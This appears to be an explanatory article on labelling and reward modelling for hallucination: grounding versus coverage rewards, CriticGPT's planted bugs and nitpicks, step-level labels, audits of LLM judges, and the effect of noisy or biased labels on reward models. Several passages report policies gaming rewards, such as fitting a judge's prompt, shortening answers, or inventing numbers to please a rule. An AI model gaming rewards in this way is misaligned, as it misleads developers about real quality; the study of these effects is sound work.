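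| Reward | Qwen, grounded | Qwen, coverage | DeepSeek, grounded | DeepSeek, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21% | 0.46 | 21% | 0.36 |
| Grounding only | 41% | 0.33 | 51% | 0.16 |
| Coverage only | 10% | 0.55 | 15% | 0.53 |
| Half of each | 26% | 0.48 | 50% | 0.46 |
| Grounding, coverage and relevance | 27% | 0.50 | 38% | 0.46 |

With the DeepSeek model, giving half the weight to coverage almost tripled the coverage score compared with the grounding-only reward, while grounding fell by one point. With Qwen, the same change erased most of the gain in grounding. Only the three-part reward improved both models on every measure, including creative writing and a separate benchmark of checklist tasks. However, the judge used the same prompt in training and evaluation, so the models may partly have learned to satisfy that judge.

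A cruder weakness appeared in an earlier run, where the DeepSeek model's answers became much shorter within a few training steps under the grounding-only reward. The team then gave a fixed penalty to answers too short to judge.

Labelling with a rubric relies on its points being the ones the user needs. In a pilot with 75 questions, the merged lists covered what a range of other models included in their answers, which suggests that the lists omit little but doesn't show that every point belongs there. A point becomes required if either of the two models writing the rubric marks it as required, so the merged rubric can have more required points than either model's own list. For someone who wants one date, the best reply may be a one-line answer that scores poorly. Training only for coverage raised the number of factual sentences in Qwen's answers from 16.0 to 36.0, and a user might not want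 all of them.

### Invented bugs and trivial ones

Code reviews can go wrong in much the same two ways as the answers about the bridge. A review may invent a bug, as B invented the tram line, or it may raise a real but trivial point, which reviewers call a nitpick. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* describes nitpicks as small complaints that don't help. Like C, a nitpick contains nothing false, but its fault is adding an unneeded point rather than omitting a needed one.

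McAleese and colleagues asked contractors whether each CriticGPT review contained at least one nitpick and, separately, whether it contained at least one fake problem. The contractors answered on a scale from 1 (no) to 7 (yes), with 4 for unsure. They also rated whether the review missed any severe problem, whether it found a particular known bug, how concise it was and how good it was overall. The reward model was trained only on the overall rating, so it had to learn from that one number how much a nitpick matters compared with a fake problem.

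For most of the training data, the contractors first planted the bug themselves:

1. A contractor edited code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, and described it as a reviewer would.
2. The contractor checked that an existing AI reviewer missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the team didn't strictly enforce this.
3. The same contractor ranked three AI reviews together with a "gold" review based on the description from step 1.

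The planted bug gives the raters a known fact to check a review against, but nitpicks remain a matter of opinion. The raters agreed more often on whether a review had found the bug than on whether it contained nitpicks or was comprehensive. Reviewers trained only on unmodified code did much worse, which McAleese and colleagues attribute to lower agreement among the raters. The contractors also tended to rate their own gold reviews too highly.

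Training on planted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave out kinds of error that were rare among them. The planted bugs were more severe and harder to find than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert more natural bugs, and the self-play generator of Yang and colleagues later did something similar with false answers. Neither approach would label outputs as trivial, because a planted flaw is meant to be significant.

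### Trading missed bugs against false ones

A review that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug, and also more likely to contain a nitpick or an invented one. McAleese and colleagues control this balance with a search that runs when the reviewer is in use:

1. The system makes CriticGPT begin a comment by inserting the mark that opens a quotation from the code, then samples four continuations.
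2. The reward model scores them, and the system keeps the best two.
3. The system forces another quotation in each of the two and samples four continuations again. It does this three times, which brings the total to 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 reviews.
4. It picks the review with the highest value of

reward model score + m × number of quoted passages.

Each comment in a review adds m to its score, so a higher m favors longer reviews. Suppose a review with two comments scores 1.5 before this bonus, and a review with five comments scores 0.9. The shorter review wins by 1.7 to 1.4 at m = 0.1, but the longer one wins by 2.4 to 2.1 at m = 0.3. Raising m makes the reviewer miss fewer bugs but raise more false or trivial ones, and changing it requires no retraining.

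The experiments don't determine the best value of m, because that would take a separate round of data collection and policy training for each value, which the team considered too expensive. McAleese and colleagues also ask whether a review that finds a serious bug but makes one false claim is better than a review with two minor quibbles and no errors. This is the choice between B and C in another form, and here many programmers would pick the review with the false claim, because they can check a suspected bug only if someone mentions it.

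On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to those of human contractors in 63% of comparisons, but the human reviews contained far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. When contractors edited CriticGPT's reviews, the rate of nitpicks and invented bugs was between the two, because they often deleted its comments.

The reviewer also found weaknesses in mostly non-code ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second rater lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when second raters had no review to read.

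### Correct steps that achieve nothing

In step-by-step solutions, a valid but weak output is a correct step that doesn't bring the solution closer. Lightman and colleagues label such steps "neutral" and require a "positive" step to also make progress. At first, their annotators built solutions by repeatedly choosing from suggested steps, but these solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. The team later had annotators label complete solutions instead, stopping at the first wrong step.

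How often such steps occur depends on the task. In *PSPO*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) had people label the steps of solutions to six kinds of problems involving numbers. About 10% of the labels were neutral overall, and the share ranged from 3% to 14% across the six datasets. The reward for a step is the probability that it is positive, so a neutral step scores low even though it is correct.

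FG-PRM scores a whole solution by multiplying its step probabilities, which penalises longer solutions. At 0.9 per step, three steps give 0.73 and six give 0.53. PSPO takes the nth root of the product, where n is the number of steps, which gives 0.9 in both cases. It then multiplies the result by a curve that peaks at just under four steps. The factor is about 1.0 for four steps, 0.68 for one and 0.74 for eight. This discourages both padding and jumping to the answer, but it assumes that the right length is the same for every problem, so a solution to a hard problem that needs eight steps loses about a quarter of its reward.

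Written criteria for useless steps aren't easy to apply either. *VersaPRM* (2025) grades steps as "good", "OK" or "bad". An OK step is correct but is redundant or makes little progress, and the category includes encouragement such as "Good job!" A sensible step counts as good even if it turns out to lead in the wrong direction, and a correct step counts as bad if it takes a lot of work to verify.

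Two models can easily disagree about such cases. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a language model to label each step taken by systems that search for documents while they reason. Stronger models audited these labels and agreed closely with those for answers (kappa 0.82) and moderately with those for searches (0.52). Agreement was barely above chance (0.12) for reasoning steps, where the question was whether the step added useful new information. Reasoning steps made up only 10% of the audit, so that last figure is imprecise.

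Continuations, which Math-Shepherd uses to label steps, can measure progress without asking for an opinion. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) applies them to reasoning about software tests, and labels each step by comparing its score with the previous step's. People checked 450 of the step labels and corrected 46.

A useless step leaves the chance of success about the same, so its label depends on the threshold. If six of eight continuations succeed both before and after the step, the ratio of the later success rate to the earlier one is 1. A threshold of 0.8 would label the step positive, and a threshold of 1.1 would label it negative. But the higher threshold would also reject every step of a solution that was already certain to succeed, including the steps needed to finish it.

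## How often automatic labels are right

When people check automatic labels by hand, they often reject about one in ten. For example, they rejected 46 of the 450 step labels for software tests. These error rates are hard to compare because they depend on which definition of hallucination the checkers use, how long the outputs are and how well people agree. Valjakka and colleagues examined these factors using 900 answers.

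The 300 questions came in roughly equal numbers from three datasets. TriviaQA questions are about single facts, HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and TruthfulQA questions target common misconceptions. Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered every question. One annotator labelled all 900 answers, comparing each with the dataset's short reference answer and consulting Wikipedia or the web if the reference didn't settle a claim. The annotator found hallucinations in 401 answers (45%).

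### The two criteria in symbols

Valjakka and colleagues write reference faithfulness and factual correctness as formulas. Let a be an answer, c a claim in it, and R the reference. R ⊨ c means that the reference gives enough evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts c. A label of 1 marks a hallucination:

- y_faith = 1 if a contains a claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold.
- y_fact = 1 if a contains a claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c holds, or which is specific enough to check and false.

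For answer D about the bridge, y_faith = 1 and y_fact = 0, because the source text doesn't mention the steel span but the claim is true. The formulas agree on the other three answers, so a labeller that applied the wrong criterion perfectly would mislabel only D. Answers like D are common when the reference is a single name, because models often add true details to it.

### What Cohen's kappa measures

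Automatic labeling can go wrong, as it did on the 300 answers from Mistral-7B. The annotator marked 153 of them (51%) as hallucinated, but GPT-5.4, with a prompt that defined hallucination in terms of faithfulness, marked 297 (99%).

| | Annotator: hallucinated | Annotator: correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4: hallucinated | 153 | 144 |
| GPT-5.4: correct | 0 | 3 |

The two agree on 156 answers, or 52%. That sounds like a weak but real signal, yet a program that called every answer a hallucination would score 51%. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

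κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both labellers kept their own rates but assigned labels at random. Here p_e = 0.51 × 0.99 + 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.51, so κ = (0.52 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.02. The labels contain almost no information about which answers are factually correct.

When prompted to judge factual correctness, GPT-5.4 flagged 40 correct answers as hallucinations and missed 17 actual hallucinations. Raw agreement rose to 81% and kappa to 0.62.

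### One instruction, different judges

Valjakka and colleagues ran the same comparison with seven judges. The table shows each judge's total errors over all 900 answers and its average kappa over the three models that wrote them. A false alarm is a correct answer that the judge marked as hallucinated.

| Judge | Faithfulness prompt: false alarms / misses | Kappa | Factual prompt: false alarms / misses | Kappa |
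|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 / 4 | 0.19 | 76 / 47 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 / 15 | 0.41 | 58 / 66 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 / 50 | 0.51 | 65 / 90 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 / 43 | 0.72 | 54 / 58 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 / 61 | 0.47 | 51 / 136 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 / 48 | 0.30 | 95 / 122 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 / 108 | 0.29 | 26 / 260 | 0.33 |

The two strongest judges differ most under the faithfulness prompt. GPT-5.4 flagged 76% of the 499 correct answers and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 17%, but the two were nearly level when the prompt asked for factual correctness. GPT-5.4 may just have followed the faithfulness prompt more literally, since that prompt counts any claim without support in the reference as a hallucination and forbids outside knowledge. Nobody labelled the answers for faithfulness, so the experiment can't show which judge applied that criterion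 better, but the gap does show that a developer can't predict from a judge's general ability how it will interpret an instruction.

Most of the factual prompt's advantage came from its definition, which a short prompt can state in two sentences, rather than from its greater length or its decision tree. The team tested this by giving GPT-5-mini a short and a structured version of each criterion. For faithfulness, kappa was 0.41 with the short prompt and 0.31 with the structured one. For factuality, it was 0.71 and 0.74.

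The smallest judges labeled poorly even with a clear definition. All seven judges passed a check with six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition, but Llama-3-8B then missed 260 of the 401 real hallucinations under the same prompt. Passing a few simple cases is therefore poor evidence that a judge can label ordinary outputs.

### Removing the true additions

If true additions cause the false alarms, deleting them should remove the false alarms. Valjakka and colleagues took the 140 answers that both their main annotator and a second one had marked free of hallucination. GPT-5.6 Sol cut each answer down to its core, and was allowed only to delete words, not change or reorder them. People checked the results and rejected two. The remaining 138 answers shrank from an average of 48 words to 16.

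GPT-5-mini, with the faithfulness prompt, flagged 73 of the full answers (53%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23%). Forty-five answers went from flagged to accepted when shortened, and four went from accepted to flagged. One of the 45 correctly named Melbourne as the city the River Yarra flows through and added that it is the capital of Victoria, which the one-word reference doesn't mention.

True additions explain more than half of these false alarms, but 28 answers stayed flagged after the additions were removed. The test also can't separate the effect of the additions' content from that of their length, because removing an addition also shortens the answer.

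### Word overlap and strict entailment

Many studies of hallucination detectors use labels that are easier to compute than these, such as labels based on ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The Yarra answer has 19 words, one of which is the reference, "Melbourne". Its precision is 1/19 and its recall is 1, so the usual average of the two, 2PR / (P + R), is 0.10. Published studies have set the cut-off for a correct answer at 0.3 or 0.5, and either would label this correct answer a hallucination.

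Valjakka and colleagues instead chose the cut-off that agreed best with the annotator on two thirds of the answers and tested it on the rest. The best values lay between 0.03 and 0.10. Cut-offs this low cause the opposite error, because a false answer passes if it repeats a few words of the reference. For example, "opened in 1934" shares two of its three words with "opened in 1932". ROUGE-L missed 195 of the 401 hallucinations, and its kappa ranged from 0.35 to 0.47 across the three models. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words instead of their spelling, did about as well.

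An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another. The team used one with 11 billion parameters, with the reference as the premise, and labelled an answer as hallucinated if the probability of entailment was below 0.5. The model flagged 468 of the 499 correct answers, for a kappa between 0.03 and 0.05. This method applies the faithfulness criterion strictly, so an answer that mentions Victoria counts as hallucinated if the reference is just "Melbourne". Lowering the cut-off to 0.01 raised kappa only to between 0.22 and 0.40.

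These label rules affect the reported accuracy of detectors. According to Valjakka and colleagues, the original study of semantic entropy labelled its sentence-length answers by asking GPT-4 whether they meant the same as the expected answer, and did not separately check whether they were true. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines a truthful answer as one that aligns in meaning with the reference or is an admission of not knowing. The labeller must then decide whether a correct answer with a true addition counts as aligned. A detector that correctly classifies the addition as true can lose points under such a rule.

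### How good the human labels are

The two annotators agreed on 271 of the 300 answers they both labelled (90.3%, kappa 0.81). With the factual prompt, the best judges, GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.7, each agreed with the first annotator on 86% to 88% of all 900 answers, only a few percentage points below the agreement between the two annotators.

With factual prompts, the hosted judges agreed with each other (average kappa 0.78) even more closely than with the annotator. They may share mistakes, which a vote among them would repeat, but they may also have been right in some cases where the annotator was wrong. The main results depend on one person's labels, and the team didn't record how often the annotators looked anything up.

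The study is also limited to English questions with short references, and the models that wrote the answers are small and at least two years old. With a single yes/no label, a wrong middle initial and an invented war count as equal errors.

Other evidence suggests that human labels can be less accurate than automatic ones. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people reviewed summaries whose labels in existing datasets conflicted with language models' verdicts. They found hallucinations in 83% of 41 summaries from one dataset and 73% of 100 from another, and the models' measured accuracy rose under the corrected labels. However, they reviewed only disputed cases, so any mistake that the models shared with the original labels remained and was still counted as correct.

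### What other audits measured

Several recent audits report higher agreement than Valjakka and colleagues found, but they cover different outputs and address different questions. Fujikawa and Sato tested GPT-5 mini on the human-labelled answers that come with TruthfulQA. *HALP* (2026) compared GPT-4 with the consensus of three experts on answers about images, and *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested a judge of code. *HIVE* (2026) checked automatic labels for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes instead of writing it word by word. In *CrossHallu* (2026), one expert fluent in Arabic and English checked GPT-4o's labels by judging the same outputs blind. In *HalluCounter* (2025), Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues compared three judges on short answers to questions with known answers.

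The hardest material was in *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026), where Llama-3.1-70B judged citations in reports that averaged roughly 800 to 1,100 tokens and drew on up to 15 documents.

| Audit | What the labels cover | Labels checked | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HALP* | Answers about images | 200 | 97% | not given |
| Fujikawa and Sato | TruthfulQA's own answers | 1,853 | 95.3% | not given |
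| *Refusing the Impossible* | Code | 138 | 94% | 0.91 |
| *HIVE* | Answers by diffusion models | 120 | 92.5% | not given |
| *CrossHallu* | Answers to questions | 180 | 91.1% | 0.82 |
| Urlana and colleagues | Short answers | 500 | 89.4–89.8% | not given |
| Dassen and colleagues | Citations in long reports | 100 | not given | 0.68 |

Some of the high figures have simple explanations. The annotators for *CrossHallu* and *HalluCounter* had a reference answer, so labelling mostly meant comparing two texts. Even then, exact string matching agreed with people only 69.4% of the time. *Refusing the Impossible* reviewed every disagreement between the human labels and the judge before computing the score. This review could change a human label to match the judge's, but it did not catch errors they shared. Most of the disagreements involved a real software package with an invented function, a small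 false detail within something true.

The low kappa for citations is less worrying given that the two people who checked them reached only 0.71 with each other. They judged whether the cited source supports the sentence, so a true sentence with the wrong source counts as a hallucination, because a reader who follows the citation won't find the fact. The judge's labels varied by less than 1.5% across sampling temperatures, which shows that it was consistent but not that it was accurate.

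Agreement also depends on which human annotator the model is compared with. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 82.4% of claims and with another on 94.1%. The two annotators labelled different samples, but part of the gap came from GPT-5.2 being stricter than the first annotator. It flagged 12 claims that this annotator accepted, apparently because it was more likely to call a borderline claim overstated.

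Labels that name the type of error are less reliable than yes/no labels. In the *HIVE* audit, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 78.3% when the label had to include the type of hallucination. For code, the judge and the human labellers agreed on the kind of behaviour in only 67% of the 42 responses that both considered hallucinated. Reward models with a separate detector for each type of error, like those in FG-PRM, would therefore have noisier training labels if the types came from a judge rather than from deliberately planted errors.

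### Preference labels

Far fewer audits cover preference labels. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) used an existing reward model to choose the better of two responses. The model's choices matched the majority vote of three people in 71.4% of cases. The sample had only 30 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the low fifties to the mid-eighties.

That figure is close to the rate at which InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another, and to the 69% to 78% that PaLM 2 reached in the comparison of human and AI feedback. But it doesn't measure the accuracy of hallucination labels, because the people rated overall usefulness as well as correctness. A high score for hallucination labels doesn't show that preference labels are right either, since the study by Valjakka and colleagues counts even "I am not sure" as free of hallucination.

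### When most outputs are correct

A judge can have a high overall agreement rate and still be wrong about many of the outputs it flags. On TruthfulQA's own answers, about half of which were correct, GPT-5 mini wrongly rejected 8.5% of the correct ones and missed 0.46% of the incorrect ones. Suppose a judge with the same error rates labels 1,000 answers from a better model, 900 of them correct. It flags about 77 correct answers and nearly all of the 100 incorrect ones, so 43% of its hallucination labels are wrong even though overall agreement is 92%.

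Amatya and colleagues found a similar imbalance when two people checked labels from VeriScore, which compares claims with search results. Among the claims they agreed on, the two people confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. When the evidence came from Wikipedia, the rates were 76% and 78%, so which label is less reliable depends on the source of evidence as well as the judge. The two people agreed on only 78% to 84% of claims, with kappas between 0.50 and 0.64.

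For a reward model, this matters more than the average, because the "unsupported" labels tell it what to penalise.

### Why agreement falls on long answers

The audit of TruthfulQA's own answers gives a kappa of about 0.9. Valjakka and colleagues paired questions from the same dataset with answers from small models, and GPT-5-mini's kappa was between 0.48 and 0.66 even with the factual prompt. The prompts differed, and GPT-5-mini may have seen the public answers in training, but the drop is still too large to ignore. In an older comparison that points the same way, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that language model judges diverged from people more on free-form TruthfulQA answers than on the shorter answers to TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

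Valjakka and colleagues found that, with the factual prompt, their three best judges disagreed with the annotator more often on longer answers. The judges disagreed on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more, and 20–23% of answers cut off by the length limit.

Yes/no labels for whole answers are less reliable when answers are longer, partly because a judge's mistake on any one claim can make the label wrong. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of true claims, independently of one another, it passes an accurate answer with three claims 91% of the time and one with thirty claims 40% of the time. The measured rates fit this pattern fairly well. If every 32 tokens added an independent 4–5% chance of disagreement, the total chance for 128 tokens, the length of the longest answers in the study, would be 15–19%.

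Judging long answers is also a different task. A reference such as "Melbourne" lets the judge check the main claim in an answer, but not the date, population figure or anecdote that follows. For those, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training, unless the developer gives it a way to look things up. An audit of short answers therefore mostly tests whether a judge can match an answer to a reference, and does little to test the knowledge that labels for long answers depend on.

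Difficult questions also contribute to the lower agreement on cut-off answers. Of the 258 answers that hit the length limit, 192 came from TruthfulQA, where the two annotators had their lowest kappa, 0.69. But the annotators handled long answers better than the judges did. The kappa between the two annotators fell from 0.83 on complete answers to 0.75 on cut-off ones, while GPT-5.4's kappa with the first annotator fell from 0.79 to 0.56.

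Valjakka and colleagues recommend checking any automatic labeller against a small set of human labels made under the intended criterion. Because of the effect of length, the answers in that set should be as long as the ones the policy will write.

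## What noisy and biased labels do to a reward model

The harm from wrong labels depends on their pattern as well as their number. A reward model can still learn which answers are better when the errors are random, though more weakly. If the errors cluster on one kind of answer, the model learns to score that kind wrongly.

### Random flips shrink the gap but keep the order

Suppose people would prefer answer A about the bridge to the vague answer C with probability p, and a labelling procedure reverses each verdict with probability ε, whatever the answers contain. The label favours A if A won and the verdict survived, or if C won and the verdict flipped. The chance of a label for A is therefore

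p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

For p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, this gives p′ = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so the ideal score gap between A and C, log(p′ / (1 − p′)), falls from 1.39 points to 0.75. Rearranging the formula for p′ gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so most labels still favour the better answer as long as ε is below one half.

Flipped labels shrink the reward gap most for strong preferences. With the same 20% of flips, the gap for a pair with p = 0.99 falls by 71%, from 4.60 points to 1.35, while the gap for a pair with p = 0.6 falls by 41%. The reward model still ranks a terrible answer last, but scores it as only somewhat worse than a good one. Best-of-N selection can tolerate this because it uses only the order. Reinforcement learning weighs the reward against the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the size of the gap matters too.

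More data can make up for random flips, but estimating p as precisely as with clean labels takes at least 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. That is 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

### Accuracy barely changes

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured the effect by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in part of the Anthropic dataset that *SEAL* also used. Wu trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and tested both on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

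Swapping 16% of the labels halved the small model's average score gap between chosen and rejected responses, while the larger model's gap halved at 33%. (The formula puts the halving point at 22% for a pair with p = 0.8.) Accuracy changed little, with the small model losing 0.9 points when 10% of the labels were swapped and 4.5 points at 30%. It fell to chance only at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Yet with 10% swapped, the small model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Most of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure because some corrected a ranking and others made one wrong.

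As the labels became noisier, the scores depended more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. With 50% swapped, the scores clustered near zero, but their order still followed length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Swapping half the labels removes any preference for long or short responses, so this ordering must come from the model or the training procedure.

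Wu also used the corrupted reward models for best-of-N selection, with up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The model trained with 50% of its labels swapped did no better than random choice, although its scores for the responses it selected kept rising with N. The test used the clean reward model to measure quality, so the result directly shows a loss of agreement with that model and only indirectly a loss of quality.

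Large errors can go unnoticed for months. Wu cites a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset that someone found only by inspecting the data by hand. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. Asking labellers to explain their choices may not expose errors. Wu had 50 people compare responses and then, in 200 trials, showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to object in 91% of these trials, and in 21% they justified the choice with details from the rejected response.

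### What 50% corruption means

A figure such as "50% noise" can describe very different amounts of damage. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on human labels with seven levels, from −3 (significantly worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (significantly better). Training also fits six thresholds that divide the gap between two responses' scores into seven ranges, one for each level, so a strong preference requires a wider gap than a slight one.

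The team corrupted a share of the labels, either by replacing each one with a random draw from the seven levels or by moving it one level up or down. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Share of labels corrupted | Random level | One level up or down |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 84.6% |

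The reward model kept most of its accuracy when 50% of its labels were randomly corrupted, while Wu's models learned nothing when 50% of theirs were swapped. The results differ because random corruption reverses fewer preferences than swapping does. A randomly drawn level has a three-in-seven chance of landing on the opposite side, so redrawing half the labels reverses only about 21% of the preferences and turns another 7% into ties. Moving a label by one level never reverses a preference and at worst changes "slightly better" to "about equal".

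The average also hides differences between tasks. With half the labels redrawn, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 61.9% on reasoning but only from 89.7% to 87.8% on safety. The reward model scored slightly higher with every label shifted than with none, so differences of a few points in this table may be due to chance.

### Errors that follow a feature

Now suppose the errors depend on what the answers contain. Answer D adds to answer A the true detail that the bridge has a steel span. For an open question, suppose people prefer answers like D in 70% of such pairs. A strict judge reverses 80% of those preferences because the source text doesn't mention the added detail, and agrees whenever people prefer the plainer answer. The labels then favour D in only 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of these pairs. The ideal score gap goes from 0.85 points in D's favour to 1.82 points against it.

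If such pairs make up a tenth of the dataset and the judge is right about all the others, fewer than 6% of its labels are wrong. An audit would find 94% accuracy, but the reward model would still learn to penalise true elaborations. Collecting ten times as many labels would only make the 14% estimate more precise. Developers run this risk when they want factual correctness but the judge labels responses by their faithfulness to a reference.

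Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, express the general point as a formula. If an output's label is wrong with probability ρ, its expected training loss is

loss with the right label + ρ × (loss with the wrong label − loss with the right label).

When ρ is above one half for some kind of output, wrong labels influence the reward model more than correct ones, no matter how accurate the dataset is on average.

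Wu also tested errors that aren't random. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The small model ranked 40% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels when the close pairs were swapped, and 23% when the clear pairs were. A judge is also most likely to mislabel close pairs, so an automatic labeller's errors may do more damage than their number suggests.

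### Judge-made errors in TRIVIA+

Experiments with real judges give less clear results. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a collection of 3,224 samples in which a model answers a question from supplied documents. The documents for each question total 9,300 characters on average and 94,000 at most. Several annotators labelled each sentence of the answers, and an answer counts as hallucinated if any sentence contradicts the documents or says something they don't mention.

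The team also made four sets of flawed training labels. One comes from a language model judge, two imitate human error by using the verdicts of annotators who disagreed with the final label, and one has labels flipped at random. The team fine-tuned Mistral-7B on each set to detect hallucinations, and tested each resulting model against the clean labels. Detecting hallucinations is a yes/no task, like that of a reward model trained on correctness labels.

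| Training labels | F1 score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.663 | 72.7% |
| Language model judge | 0.643 | 70.1% |
| All dissenting verdicts of selected annotators | 0.638 | 69.8% |
| Dissenting verdicts picked at random | 0.632 | 68.4% |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 73.2% |

Each set of flawed labels lowered the F1 score by two or three points, and Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between random errors and errors tied to particular samples. This contradicts their introduction, which presents the sample-specific errors as the harmful ones. The experiment may be too weak to reveal a difference, because even the detector trained on clean labels was mediocre. The sets may also contain different amounts of noise. Chen and colleagues give 15% for every set, but they also report that the judge was right on only 74.9% of answers.

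The flawed labels had little effect on two other detectors, both prompted language models given only a few labelled examples. Training on labels with human errors or random flips changed their F1 scores by less than 0.02.

Flawed labels did much more to distort the evaluation. One of the prompted detectors scored an F1 of 0.929 when the test labels came from the judge and 0.692 when they came from people. With random errors in the test labels, it scored 0.613, below its true level. Random errors lower a good detector's score, but a detector that shares the judge's mistakes is marked correct when it repeats them. A reward model trained and tested on labels from the same judge can score well for the same reason.

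### Labels from simple rules

*Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) shows how much of a preference label very crude features can predict. The study labelled response pairs with rules such as "prefer the longer response", based on features that differed between chosen and rejected responses in a small labelled sample. A rule gives no label when the two responses are too similar on its feature. A statistical model then weights the rules by their estimated accuracy and gives each pair a label with a confidence level. This approach is called weak supervision.

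The table shows how often four of the rules matched the existing label on the pairs where they gave a verdict. People labelled the pairs in the first two columns, and the labels in the last two come from GPT-4's ratings.

| Preferred response | Anthropic pairs | MT-Bench | UltraFeedback, original scores | UltraFeedback, recalculated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The longer one | 52.4% | 70.0% | 57.0% | 67.4% |
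| The one that is harder to read | 52.7% | 60.5% | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| The one with a more positive tone | 52.4% | 59.4% | 55.1% | 55.9% |
| The one with more numbers in it | 53.3% | 63.5% | 61.4% | 71.7% |

These figures show that a reward model can predict many labels without judging whether anything is true. They don't prove that the labellers were biased, since an answer is often longer because it is more complete. The rule about numbers is the most worrying for hallucination. It was right on almost 72% of the recalculated UltraFeedback pairs it covered, and a policy can satisfy it by inventing numbers.

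The rules do not measure factual accuracy. In one example from the Anthropic data, the task was to find the year Nebraska joined the union. One response was "1867" and the other was "What year?", and the weighted rules ranked the second higher.

Small amounts of rule-made data still helped when there were few original labels. With 2,419 original UltraFeedback labels, adding the 1,890 most confident rule-made ones raised the reward model's F1 score from 61.3% to 63.4%. Adding 21,242 lowered it to 59.3%. Scores eventually declined as more rule-made labels were added on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, MT-Bench, 16,522 rule-made labels for new responses raised the score from 71.2% to 78.2%, but the test set had only 386 examples and the results fluctuated.

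The flip-rate formula helps explain why the Anthropic pairs gained so little. The combined rules matched the original labels on only 53% of the pairs. Even if the errors were random, almost 300 such labels would supply only as much information as one correct label.

### Common biases and what to do about them

Length is the most studied bias. Longer answers tend to include more of what the user asked for, so a labeller can use length as a shortcut for quality, and a reward model can learn the shortcut directly. The usual remedy is to match the two responses in length, as Franzone and colleagues did for legal answers, or to add pairs in which the shorter response is better.

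The order of the answers affects people as well as models. In an experiment that Wu describes, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. The largest judge in the RLAIF study chose by position on 18% of pairs. If a developer shows the judge each pair once in random order, the labels for those pairs are random and about half of them are wrong, or about 9% of all labels. These errors act as random noise for a reward model, which scores each response separately, without information about their order. The harm is greater if the pipeline always lists one model's answers first, because the labels then favor that model. Averaging over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, removes both problems.

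A judge may also favour its own style. Text that resembles a model's own writing is more probable under that model, and the judge may score it higher for that reason. In the caption experiments by Li, Fan and colleagues, a reward model whose labels depended on who wrote each response did worse than chance on pairs of machine-written responses. Possible remedies therefore include taking both responses from the same model and using a judge from a different developer.

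A related problem, preference leakage, occurs when a judge favours models trained on data from the judge itself or a closely related model. Suppose one model writes the training answers, and the same model, a later version or another member of its family judges the trained policy. The policy has learned the writer's style and blind spots, which the judge shares, so the policy's score rises without its answers improving. The TRIVIA+ results suggest how large the effect could be. A prompted detector there gained 0.24 in F1 just because another language model had supplied the test labels. Developers can reduce the risk by using unrelated models for writing, labelling and evaluation, and by keeping a human-labelled test set.

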